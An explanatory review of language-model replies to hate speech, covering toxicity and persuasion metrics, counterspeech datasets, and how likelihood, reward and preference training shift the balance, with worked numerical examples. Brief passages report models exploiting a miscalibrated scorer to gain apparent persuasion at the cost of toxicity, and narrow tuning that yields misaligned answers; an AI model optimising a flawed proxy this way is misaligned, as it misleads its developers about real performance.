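# Effectiveness and toxicity in language-model replies to hate speech, and how training objectives shift the balance

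## Replies to hate speech, and how their effect and toxicity are measured

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful message or tries to calm the exchange, as an alternative to deleting the message. It comes from individual users who respond spontaneously, organised groups such as the Swedish network #jagärhar, and the staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that work against online hate. Researchers now also train language models to write such replies, and several report that the more forceful a model's replies are, the more toxic they are. They also report that the training objective (the quantity that training increases or decreases) determines the balance between the two. Whether this pattern is real depends a good deal on how forcefulness and toxicity are measured.

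A reply to hate speech can aim to change the mind or conduct of the person who posted it, support the people it attacks, or offer bystanders another view, according to *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a review of 100 papers. *Counterspeech* (Buerger, 2024), a literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, reports that most of the counterspeakers interviewed for the project care more about the audience than about converting the person who posted. Buerger defines a reply as effective if it dissuades onlookers from joining in the abuse or moves them to speak up against it.

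The reasons for using models to write replies are mostly practical. Good replies take time and expertise, and the people who write them spend long hours reading abuse. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, also cite the risk of retaliation and note that there are too many hateful posts for any group of volunteers to answer by hand.

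Definitions of counterspeech differ. Chung and colleagues' review, like much of the literature, describes it as non-aggressive speech. In *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) counted any direct comment under a hateful YouTube video that opposed the hatred, including abusive comments. Studying the toxicity of counterspeech requires the broader definition, because the narrower one excludes toxic replies by definition.

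In the preprint of their review, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) use the example "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources". A bland reply might be, "There are good people in every community, and kindness costs nothing." This is inoffensive but doesn't dispute the claim. A factual and firm reply, adapted from one of the review's samples, might be, "That is false. Migrants on the whole pay more into public finances than they take out, and calling them invaders is unacceptable." An insulting reply might be, "Only an idiot would believe that." The firm and insulting replies both reject the claim, but only the insulting one attacks the person who made it.

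### Why force and toxicity might go together

One argument for a link between effectiveness and toxicity is that open condemnation shows bystanders that the group disapproves, and condemnation is rarely gentle. Zapata, Sulik and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders' collective responses set the norm against hate speech*, tested whether bystanders' responses signal a norm, using illustrated scenarios shown to participants in the UK. In an experiment with 329 people, the silence or intervention of three bystanders changed how harmful a hateful incident seemed, but that of a single bystander did not. In a further experiment with 269 people, only unanimous opposition reduced the perceived harm. These results are decent evidence that opposition can signal a norm, but they lend little support to a harsh tone, since people can oppose something without insulting anyone. A lone reply from a model is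 also more like the response of a single bystander than that of a group.

Another argument concerns the examples from which models learn. On social media, force and insult arrive together. Mathew and colleagues labelled 6,898 counterspeech comments by strategy, allowing several labels per comment, and found hostile language in 39.74% of them. Only about 11% presented facts, and about 13% had a positive tone. Swear words were roughly twice as frequent in the counterspeech as in the other comments under the same videos. A model that imitates such comments has no particular reason to pick up the opposition and leave the swearing behind. (The researchers picked the videos themselves, by searching for phrases of hatred against Jews, Black people and LGBT people, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.)

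Cautious replies can also be empty, because the easiest way to avoid offence is to assert nothing, as the bland reply about kindness does. Cima and colleagues list relevance among the properties of a good reply because generic replies often have little impact. If a training method or safety instruction penalises rudeness and nothing else rewards substance, a model can satisfy it by saying less.

A familiar objection is that people hold their views more stubbornly when attacked. Mathew and colleagues write that hostile language may get an author to delete a comment or even an account, but is unlikely to calm the exchange or persuade the author to recant. The online-safety site NetFamilyNews, in advice adapted partly from a 2016 guide by Benesch and colleagues, warns that insults can escalate a conflict and that talking down to people can shut down communication. On this view, a toxic reply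 is less persuasive, and the supposed trade-off disappears or even reverses.

Both of those sources state an expectation without testing it. The evidence on bystanders is also mixed. Buerger's review finds that civil comments tend to encourage civil comments, but studies disagree about whether rudeness spreads the same way. Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling hate speech online*, compared four types of reply, one of which abused the perpetrator, in an experiment with 250 adults in the UK. Overall, counterspeech did not change how the participants intended to respond to the hate.

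Part of the dispute is about the audience. A harsh reply that hardens its target might still show onlookers where the group stands, so whether harshness works depends on whom it is meant to affect. The other part is about the word "force", which can mean either evidence and direct rebuttal or contempt. Nothing in the arguments above shows that a model needs contempt to present evidence.

### Four stand-ins for effectiveness

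Strictly, a reply's effectiveness is how far it changes beliefs or behaviour. Researchers can't observe this for the thousands of replies a model produces during training and testing, so they measure a proxy instead. Four proxies are common, and a result about "effective" replies means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

The cheapest way to estimate a reply's effect is to rate its text with a classifier. An argument quality score, from 0 to 1, estimates how good an argument the reply makes. Researchers sometimes add a stance score, from -1 (opposes the hateful claim) to 1 (supports it). Because scoring each reply costs almost nothing, these scores can also serve as a reward in training. They don't measure how readers respond, and a well-built argument may bore or annoy the person it answers, or never reach them.

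Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) built a more detailed classifier of this kind in *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*. They annotated 4,214 replies on six dimensions: clarity, evidence, rebuttal, fairness, emotional appeal and fit with the audience. Their best model reached an average F1 of 0.96 when trained and tested on the combined data (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.66 when the model was trained on expert replies and tested on replies from Twitter. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether the dimensions correspond to any effect on human users.

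In their annotations, replies by experts averaged 1.47 for evidence on a scale from 1 to 3, against 1.07 for replies by ordinary Twitter users. For fairness, meaning a respectful tone, the averages were 2.95 and 2.35. The better-supported group of replies was thus also the more polite one, the opposite of what a trade-off between force and politeness would produce. This is limited evidence, because the two groups differ in author, setting and topic, and the comparison is between groups rather than individual replies. The overall effectiveness score also includes fairness, so a rude reply scores lower whatever its effect on a reader. Cima and colleagues avoid this problem by listing politeness and persuasiveness as separate properties.

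A second substitute is a rater's opinion of how persuasive or effective a reply seems. Raters can pick up tone and relevance that a classifier misses. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) reports that replies with more empathy and a more positive tone were associated with higher ratings of effectiveness. But the rater is usually not the person who posted the hate, and probably does not share that person's views. Raters may also favor replies they think ought to work, so high ratings for polite replies could reflect a preference for politeness rather than its power to persuade.

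A third measure is the predicted incivility of the conversation after a reply. The researcher collects old threads in which someone answered a hateful comment, measures how uncivil the later comments were, and trains a classifier to predict that outcome from the comment and the reply. The classifier can then score replies that nobody has posted. According to Damo and colleagues, Yu and colleagues proposed a measure of conversation incivility in 2024, arguing that counterspeech should be judged by its effect on the discussion. This approach comes closer to measuring consequences than rating the text does, but it is still a forecast based on correlations. Polite replies may occur mostly in communities that would have stayed polite anyway, and a thread that goes quiet because everyone has left in disgust can look like a success.

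The last measure is observed behaviour, meaning whether authors post less hate or delete what they wrote, and whether bystanders join in. Field experiments record this, and of the four measures it is the closest to a reply's actual effect. It still reveals little about belief. The deletion that Mathew and colleagues describe would count as a success for hostile language on this measure, though the author's opinion may not have changed. Buerger also points out that a decision to stay out of a conversation leaves no trace to count.

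### What a toxicity score measures

Toxicity looks easier to measure than effect, because it seems to be a property of the text. Most researchers use a classifier that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Annotators labelled many comments based on this definition, and the model learned to predict their labels from the wording. It also returns separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack.

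In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They explain that its score expresses the model's confidence that a text is toxic, not the text's severity or the share of annotators who object to it. Jigsaw set the scale with a sample that was half toxic and half harmless. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore does not mean that replies became half as rude. Perspective also scores each text alone, without the message it answers.

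Comparisons across time are even less reliable, because Jigsaw retrained the scoring model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. If one paper reports lower toxicity than an older one, the difference may come from changes in the scoring model.

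As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw will keep it active only until December 31 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore the replies from earlier experiments. Most researchers who choose an open alternative use Detoxify, which anyone can download and run. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

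The worst problem for counterspeech is that a reply that rebuts a hateful claim often has to repeat it. Philosophers of language distinguish *using* words from *mentioning* them. The author of the post about immigrants uses the word "invading", while someone who answers "calling them invaders is unacceptable" mentions the idea only to reject it. A classifier that depends heavily on surface wording tends to miss this difference.

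Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often classifiers mistake counterspeech for the harmful speech it answers. They paired harmful statements with replies, for both hate speech and misinformation, and found that a reply shared on average a run of 3.44 words with the statement it answered. In the hate-speech test, which used replies by human experts, Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies as hateful, give or take about 7.5 percentage points. Its insult score flagged only 4.4%, so most of the replies flagged for toxicity were probably not insulting anybody. The insult score also missed 61% of the actual hate speech, compared with 37% for the toxicity score, so it is not a general remedy, but it seems the better of the two for judging whether a reply abuses its reader. Gligorić and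 colleagues also traced the errors to identity terms and to the strength of the stance a reply takes.

Perspective did far worse in an earlier test, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which uses short sentences, many of them from templates, to probe specific weaknesses of hate-speech detectors. It correctly classified only 15.6% of the sentences that denounced hate by quoting it, and 18.4% of those that denounced it by referring to it directly, such as a demand that someone stop calling a group disgusting. These error rates are much higher than the 20% above because the HateCheck sentences are hard by design and average about nine words, so the hateful phrase makes up much of the text. The error rate for a model's replies presumably depends on how much of the hateful message they repeat.

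Errors in toxicity scoring could exaggerate the supposed trade-off between effectiveness and toxicity. If a change in training makes a model's replies more specific, so that they name the group under attack, quote the claim and call it unacceptable, their argument quality score may well rise. Their toxicity score may rise too, even if they contain no rude words, and at least part of that increase would be measurement error. The opposite error is also possible. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate that relies on implication, and it might also miss a condescending reply in clean language. Because neither error can be detected from the toxicity score alone, someone has to read the replies, or at least check the insult score.

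### The datasets

Most of the training and test material comes from a few datasets. CONAN (2019) pairs anti-Muslim messages with replies written by NGO workers, in English, French and Italian. MultiCONAN (Multi-Target CONAN, Fanton and colleagues, 2021) covers several targeted groups, and its material was drafted by a language model, then checked and edited by NGO workers. IntentCONANv2 labels each reply with an intent, such as informing or denouncing. It succeeds a dataset for which academics wrote new replies to MultiCONAN's hateful messages. The benchmark of Qian and colleagues (2019) adds crowdworkers' interventions to hateful conversations from Reddit and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Its Reddit part has 5,020 conversations.

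In all of these datasets, people wrote or edited the reference replies (those paired with the hateful messages) for the purpose. That weakens the argument from social-media examples. The expert replies that Damo and colleagues found so respectful come from CONAN, so tuning on them exposes a model to very little abuse. Any hostility in its output more likely comes from its earlier training on web text or from the training objective.

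Counterspeech research also relies on too few datasets. In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 computer-science publications on counterspeech and found that close to half reused an existing dataset, and two thirds of those drew on the CONAN family. Because these datasets have been public for years, Dinkar and colleagues suspect that commercial models were trained on some of them. If so, a model could match a reference reply because it had memorized it.

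## How likelihood, reward and preference training change a model's replies

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities. Likelihood tuning can raise the probability of example replies, reward tuning that of replies that a scoring function rates highly, and preference tuning that of one reply relative to another. Any of these can make a model ruder or more polite, but for different reasons.

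Here, $x$ is the hateful message, $y$ is a reply, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss is a quantity that training minimizes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can answer the post about invading immigrants in only three ways:

| Reply | Starting probability | Persuasion | Toxicity |
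|---|---|---|---|
| A, firm and factual | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| B, harsh | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C, bland | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The model's average persuasion is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55, and its average toxicity, calculated the same way, is about 0.15. B makes up a fifth of the replies but contributes about four fifths of the toxicity.

### Likelihood tuning copies its examples

Likelihood tuning takes a dataset of messages with example replies and minimises

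$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lik}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the message and reply in pair $i$. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the example replies.

This formula has no term for tone. The loss is lowest when the model gives each reply as often as the examples do. If 40% of the examples resembled A, 40% resembled B and 20% resembled C, a perfectly trained model would be harsh 40% of the time, which is roughly the share of hostile comments that Mathew and colleagues found in YouTube counterspeech. Its average toxicity would rise to 0.26. If every example resembled A, persuasion would rise to 0.6 and toxicity would fall to 0.05. Likelihood tuning can therefore improve both at once if someone has written replies that are both persuasive and low in toxicity.

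*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) points out that the DPO loss does not distinguish serious errors from minor ones, and that it pushes the model to give some probability even to the poor examples in the dataset. Cima and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a dataset of Reddit interventions consistently worsened toxicity.

Good examples do not fully solve the problem either, because the loss has no term that lowers the probability of bad replies. In a pilot experiment for *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other, and tuned a small model on only the preferred answers. The probability of the rejected answers also rose, to a comparable level. Both kinds of answer are dialogue on the same subject, so learning to produce one also makes a model better at producing the other. A model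 tuned only on polite counterspeech might likewise become somewhat more likely to produce rude counterspeech.

Likelihood training on persuasive examples also makes a model's texts more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, recorded the opinions of 835 people in the US before and after they read texts on ten political issues. One group read texts by a model tuned on conspiracy web pages, which stopped it from refusing persuasive tasks. Another read texts by the same model after further likelihood tuning on persuasive arguments. The extra tuning raised the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The study measured the effect on readers, which is better evidence than a classifier's rating, but the texts were not replies to hate speech.

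### Reward tuning follows the scorer

In reward tuning the model writes its own replies, and a scoring function $r(x,y)$ gives each one a number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

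The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over the messages in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the model's replies to them, so the first part is the average score of those replies. The second is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reward tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

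$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd replies that are unlike the scorer's training data and get high scores by mistake, or it could give the same high-scoring answer to every input.

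This objective is not differentiable because text consists of discrete tokens, so researchers usually optimise it with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples replies, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more probable in small steps.

The divergence is not symmetric, and papers differ on its direction. Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, print it with the two models swapped. Their version penalizes the trained model most when it stops giving replies that the original model often gave, whereas the version above penalizes it most when it starts giving replies that the original model rarely gave.

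Tone affects this kind of training only through the score. If harsh replies score higher, they become more likely, even if the model was never trained on a harsh example labelled as good.

### The invented example, worked through

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues also give:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Each reply's new probability is its old one multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. The factor $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, which has too many possible replies, but with three replies it is easy. With $\beta = 0.2$, three different rewards give these results:

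| Reward | Reply | Score | exp(score / 0.2) | × starting probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A | 0.600 | 20.09 | 10.04 | 0.450 |
| | B | 0.800 | 54.60 | 10.92 | 0.490 |
| | C | 0.300 | 4.48 | 1.34 | 0.060 |
| Persuasion minus half the toxicity | A | 0.575 | 17.73 | 8.86 | 0.703 |
| | B | 0.500 | 12.18 | 2.44 | 0.193 |
| | C | 0.295 | 4.37 | 1.31 | 0.104 |
| Persuasion, with B's lowered to 0.5 | A | 0.600 | 20.09 | 10.04 | 0.726 |
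| | B | 0.500 | 12.18 | 2.44 | 0.176 |
| | C | 0.300 | 4.48 | 1.34 | 0.097 |

When the reward is persuasion alone, the products add up to 22.31, and B's share grows from 0.2 to 10.92 / 22.31 = 0.49. Average persuasion rises from 0.55 to 0.450 × 0.6 + 0.490 × 0.8 + 0.060 × 0.3 = 0.68. Average toxicity more than doubles, from 0.15 to 0.32, only because the most persuasive reply is also the toxic one.

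The KL penalty stops the model from always answering with B. Always choosing B would give a persuasion of 0.8, but the divergence would be log(1 / 0.2) = 1.61, and the penalty of 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32 would leave 0.48. The solution in the table has a divergence of 0.29 and a value of 0.62 after the penalty. A lower $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving towards B. At $\beta$ = 0.05, persuasion reaches 0.79 and toxicity 0.58.

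Subtracting half the toxicity from the reward brings B's score below A's. The model trained on this reward scores 0.61 for persuasion and 0.15 for toxicity. It is more persuasive than the starting model and about equally toxic. Its persuasion score is 0.07 lower than that of the model trained on persuasion alone, and its toxicity is half as high.

The last three rows lower B's persuasion to 0.5 instead of changing the reward. The starting model's average persuasion is then 0.49. Rewarding persuasion alone raises it to 0.55 and slightly lowers toxicity, from 0.148 to 0.143. Subtracting half the toxicity from the reward gives persuasion of 0.56 and toxicity of 0.07, so the penalty no longer reduces persuasion. The two goals conflict only when harsh replies score higher on persuasion.

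Training uses only the scorer's ratings, which may favor harsh replies even if people don't find them more persuasive. Suppose that B's true persuasion is 0.5 but the scorer gives it 0.8. Training then produces the results in the first three rows. Persuasion rises to 0.68 by the scorer's ratings, but its true value is 0.53 and toxicity is 0.32. An accurate scorer would have led to persuasion of 0.55 and toxicity of 0.14. The researcher would report a trade-off, even though the extra toxicity did not make the model's replies more persuasive.

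### Preference tuning follows whatever separates the pairs

Scores are hard to collect from people, who find it easier to pick the better of two replies. The chosen reply is written $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. One can fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score, to these choices and then use PPO to train the language model to produce replies with higher scores.

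Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same message, so the term with $Z(x)$, the part that nobody can compute, cancels out. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the frozen copy:

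$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]\Big),\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training minimises its average over the dataset. The function $g$ compares a reply's current probability with its probability under the frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

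Only the gap between the two replies counts, and this has an awkward consequence. Suppose that in the invented example A is the chosen reply, B is the rejected one and $\beta$ is 0.1, and compare two ways in which the probabilities might move:

| | Start | Move towards A | Move towards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.02, 0.58 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.595 |
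| Average persuasion | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Average toxicity | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The move towards C has the lower loss, although it makes the chosen reply less probable. The gap widens because B's probability has fallen almost to zero, and most of that probability has gone to a bland reply that appears in no pair. Judged only by toxicity, this would look like a success. Real models can behave similarly. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected replies fell towards zero under DPO, and adding a likelihood term corrected this.

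A second difficulty is that two replies usually differ in many ways. If the chosen replies are politer, longer and better supported than the rejected ones, the model can lower its loss by using any of these differences. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) states formally that even when people's choices depend only on some features of a reply, DPO can reduce its loss through other features that happen to predict the choice. *DCRM* (2025) lists tone, politeness and sarcasm as irrelevant to the usual targets of preference training. A dataset built to teach accuracy might therefore also change how polite or sarcastic the model's replies are.

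The problem is likely to be worse when one source supplies all the chosen replies and another all the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared pairs from two models with pairs from a larger pool, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. The tuned model's accuracy in ranking the pairs differed by about 27% between the two settings, so the model had probably learned habits of the two sources along with the intended preference. Counterspeech pairs can have this structure. For instance, *Counterspeech the ultimate shield! Multi-Conditioned Counterspeech Generation through Attributed Prefix Learning* (Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty, 2025) pairs human-written replies with a model's own.

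*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests that the quality of the chosen replies limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected replies even worse helps little once the contrast is clear. If the chosen replies are polite but lack arguments, pairing them with more vicious rejected replies will not supply those arguments.

Dalmiere and colleagues measured what preference tuning adds to persuasion. After the likelihood tuning described above, they applied a variant of DPO to pairs of arguments for the same claim, treating the argument that had changed more minds as the preferred one. The average change in attitude went from 0.178 to 0.185, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The pairs came from the same dataset as the earlier examples, so perhaps the model had little left to learn from them. They caution that this result does not prove that preference tuning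 has no benefit.

### The same pairs under different objectives

Most comparisons of training objectives also change the data, so it is hard to tell which change caused a difference. Puri and Prakash (2026) kept the data fixed in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They took 1,000 pairs of medical advice, labelled the harmful answer in each pair as chosen, and used the pairs to tune language models and reward models. Then they measured how often each model ranked the harmful answer higher in 799 new pairs, most of them not about medicine.

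| Model family | Language model, untuned | After likelihood tuning | After DPO | Reward model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 0% → 87.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 0% → 91.5% |

The reward models changed most in both the Llama and Qwen families. DPO had a stronger effect than likelihood tuning on Llama but a weaker one on Qwen. The language models' rankings also did not match what they wrote, so a change in how a model ranks two given replies may not appear in the replies it generates. In free answers to general questions, the likelihood-tuned models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while DPO produced none in 800 answers.

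Their control experiment is closer to counterspeech. They tuned a Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as preferred. Afterwards it ranked harmful advice above sound advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none, and the average gap between the two scores shrank from about 37 points to 3. The gap shrank just as drastically in the models tuned on harmful advice, so Puri and Prakash attribute the shrinkage to narrow tuning in general and not to politeness. Even so, a reward model tuned to recognise polite replies may have become worse at recognising good ones, and reward tuning would pass that weakness on to the model that writes the replies.

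### ORPO is partly likelihood tuning

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also learns from pairs, but it combines the preference with ordinary likelihood tuning and needs no frozen copy. Following *RainbowPO* (2024), one can write the loss for a single pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

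where

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of a reply averaged over its $|y|$ tokens, so that long replies are not penalized for their length. The odds are the probability of producing the reply divided by the probability of not producing it. The first term of the loss is likelihood tuning on the chosen reply, and the second is the preference term. The weight $\lambda$ between them is typically small, and Hong and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models.

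ORPO's likelihood term changes the result of the DPO example. If each reply is a single token, which avoids the averaging, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the ORPO loss is 0.72 at the start, 0.36 after the move towards A and 0.92 after the move towards C. The move towards C, which made the replies blander, lowered the DPO loss but raises the ORPO loss because it makes the chosen reply less probable.

The families of methods therefore overlap. If ORPO makes a model's replies less toxic, the cause could be either the polite examples or the contrast with the rejected replies, and only a comparison with likelihood tuning on the same chosen replies can show which. Because of this overlap, ORPO also directly copies any rudeness in the chosen replies, whereas DPO picks up rudeness only where it distinguishes chosen from rejected replies.

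### The Pareto frontier and the price of toxicity

When a model is judged on two goals, there may be no single best result. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable results that no other attainable result dominates. A model on the frontier can become more persuasive only by becoming more toxic, while a model off the frontier can improve on one goal without getting worse on the other.

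In the invented example, models that always answer with A, B or C are all on the frontier, since each more persuasive reply is also more toxic. If B's persuasion were lowered to 0.5, B would no longer be on the frontier, because A would be both more persuasive and less toxic. The original starting model, with a persuasion of 0.55 and a toxicity of 0.15, is not on the frontier because it does worse on both measures than a model that always answers with A.

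The simplest way to pursue two goals is to combine them in a weighted sum, such as "persuasion minus half the toxicity". With that weight of 0.5, an extra 0.1 of toxicity is acceptable if it adds more than 0.05 of persuasion. Going from A to B adds 0.2 of persuasion and 0.55 of toxicity, or about 0.36 of persuasion per unit of toxicity, so A ranks higher if the weight is above 0.36 and B ranks higher if it is below. Researchers can't calculate the right weight. They have to judge how much rudeness a gain in persuasion would justify, even when the weight looks like a technical default. In the CoARL system, Hengle and colleagues use a simple average of stance, argument quality and non-toxicity.

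This judgment is harder because a toxicity score may measure the classifier's confidence that a reply is toxic rather than how severe the toxicity is. Switching to a different toxicity classifier may change the tradeoff between effectiveness and toxicity even if the weight stays the same.

Solving the original example again with other weights, and $\beta$ still at 0.2, gives these averages:

| Weight on toxicity | Persuasion | Toxicity |
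|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowers toxicity by 0.24, but raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by only 0.03. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that equal steps in the weight rarely give equal steps along the frontier. A researcher who tests three evenly spaced weights might therefore get three nearly identical models, or miss the region where a small loss of persuasion removes most of the toxicity.

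In the table, the tuned model at a weight of 1 scores 0.57 for effectiveness and 0.08 for toxicity. Always answering with A would be better on both, at 0.60 and 0.05, but the KL penalty keeps B and C in use because the original model used them. Some of the apparent conflict between persuasion and politeness can therefore come from keeping the tuned model close to the original.

Researchers disagree about whether a weighted sum can reach the whole frontier. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed weights miss any part where the frontier bends inwards. If A's persuasion were only 0.32, for example, it would still be more persuasive than C and less toxic than B, so no single reply would dominate it, but every weight would rank B or C above it. Jiang and colleagues prove that sweeping the weights reaches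 the whole frontier when training includes a KL penalty and can set every probability freely, among other conditions. In that ideal case, the inward bend disappears because a model can mix its replies. Answering with B 7% of the time and with C otherwise would match A's toxicity and slightly exceed its persuasion.

Real training adjusts shared parameters and cannot set each probability separately, so the warning probably still applies. As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose changing the weight given to each goal during training. They tested this mainly on mathematics problems, with accuracy, brevity and clarity as the goals. For each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms, at least one setting beat fixed weights on all three goals, though other settings did worse on some of them.

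A frontier drawn from experiments also depends on the training method. Amini and colleagues add an offset to DPO that requires a wider gap between two replies when their scores are further apart, so a viciously toxic rejected reply counts for more than a slightly rude one. They tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text and plotted toxicity against divergence from the original model. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, ordinary DPO hardly reduced toxicity at any value of $\beta$ they tried, while the version with the offset cut it almost by half and produced every point on the frontier. With 10,000 pairs, its share of the frontier fell to 57%. Someone who had tested only ordinary DPO on the smaller datasets might have concluded that a model could not become less toxic while staying so close to the original.

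## What experiments on people show about civil and harsh replies

Rewarding a model for persuasion makes it more toxic only if the scorer rates harsh replies as more persuasive, and those ratings can differ from how people respond. Several teams have therefore replied to hateful posts on social media and recorded what the posters did next. Others have measured people's opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Almost all the replies in these experiments were polite, so the results are better evidence of which civil replies work than of whether insults would work better.

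### What authors do after a reply

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Each user randomly received either one public reply or none. Some replies appealed to empathy ("For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this"), some warned that friends and family could see the post, and some used humour, such as an animal picture with the caption "Please stop tweeting". The replies came from accounts with neutral profiles and about 100 followers.

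Empathetic replies made people 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete their original post, an effect of 0.21 standard deviations. If the replies had no effect, a difference this large would arise in less than one in a hundred experiments (p = 0.009). Correcting for the number of outcomes raised the p-value to 0.053, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Humorous replies and warnings had no significant effect on any outcome.

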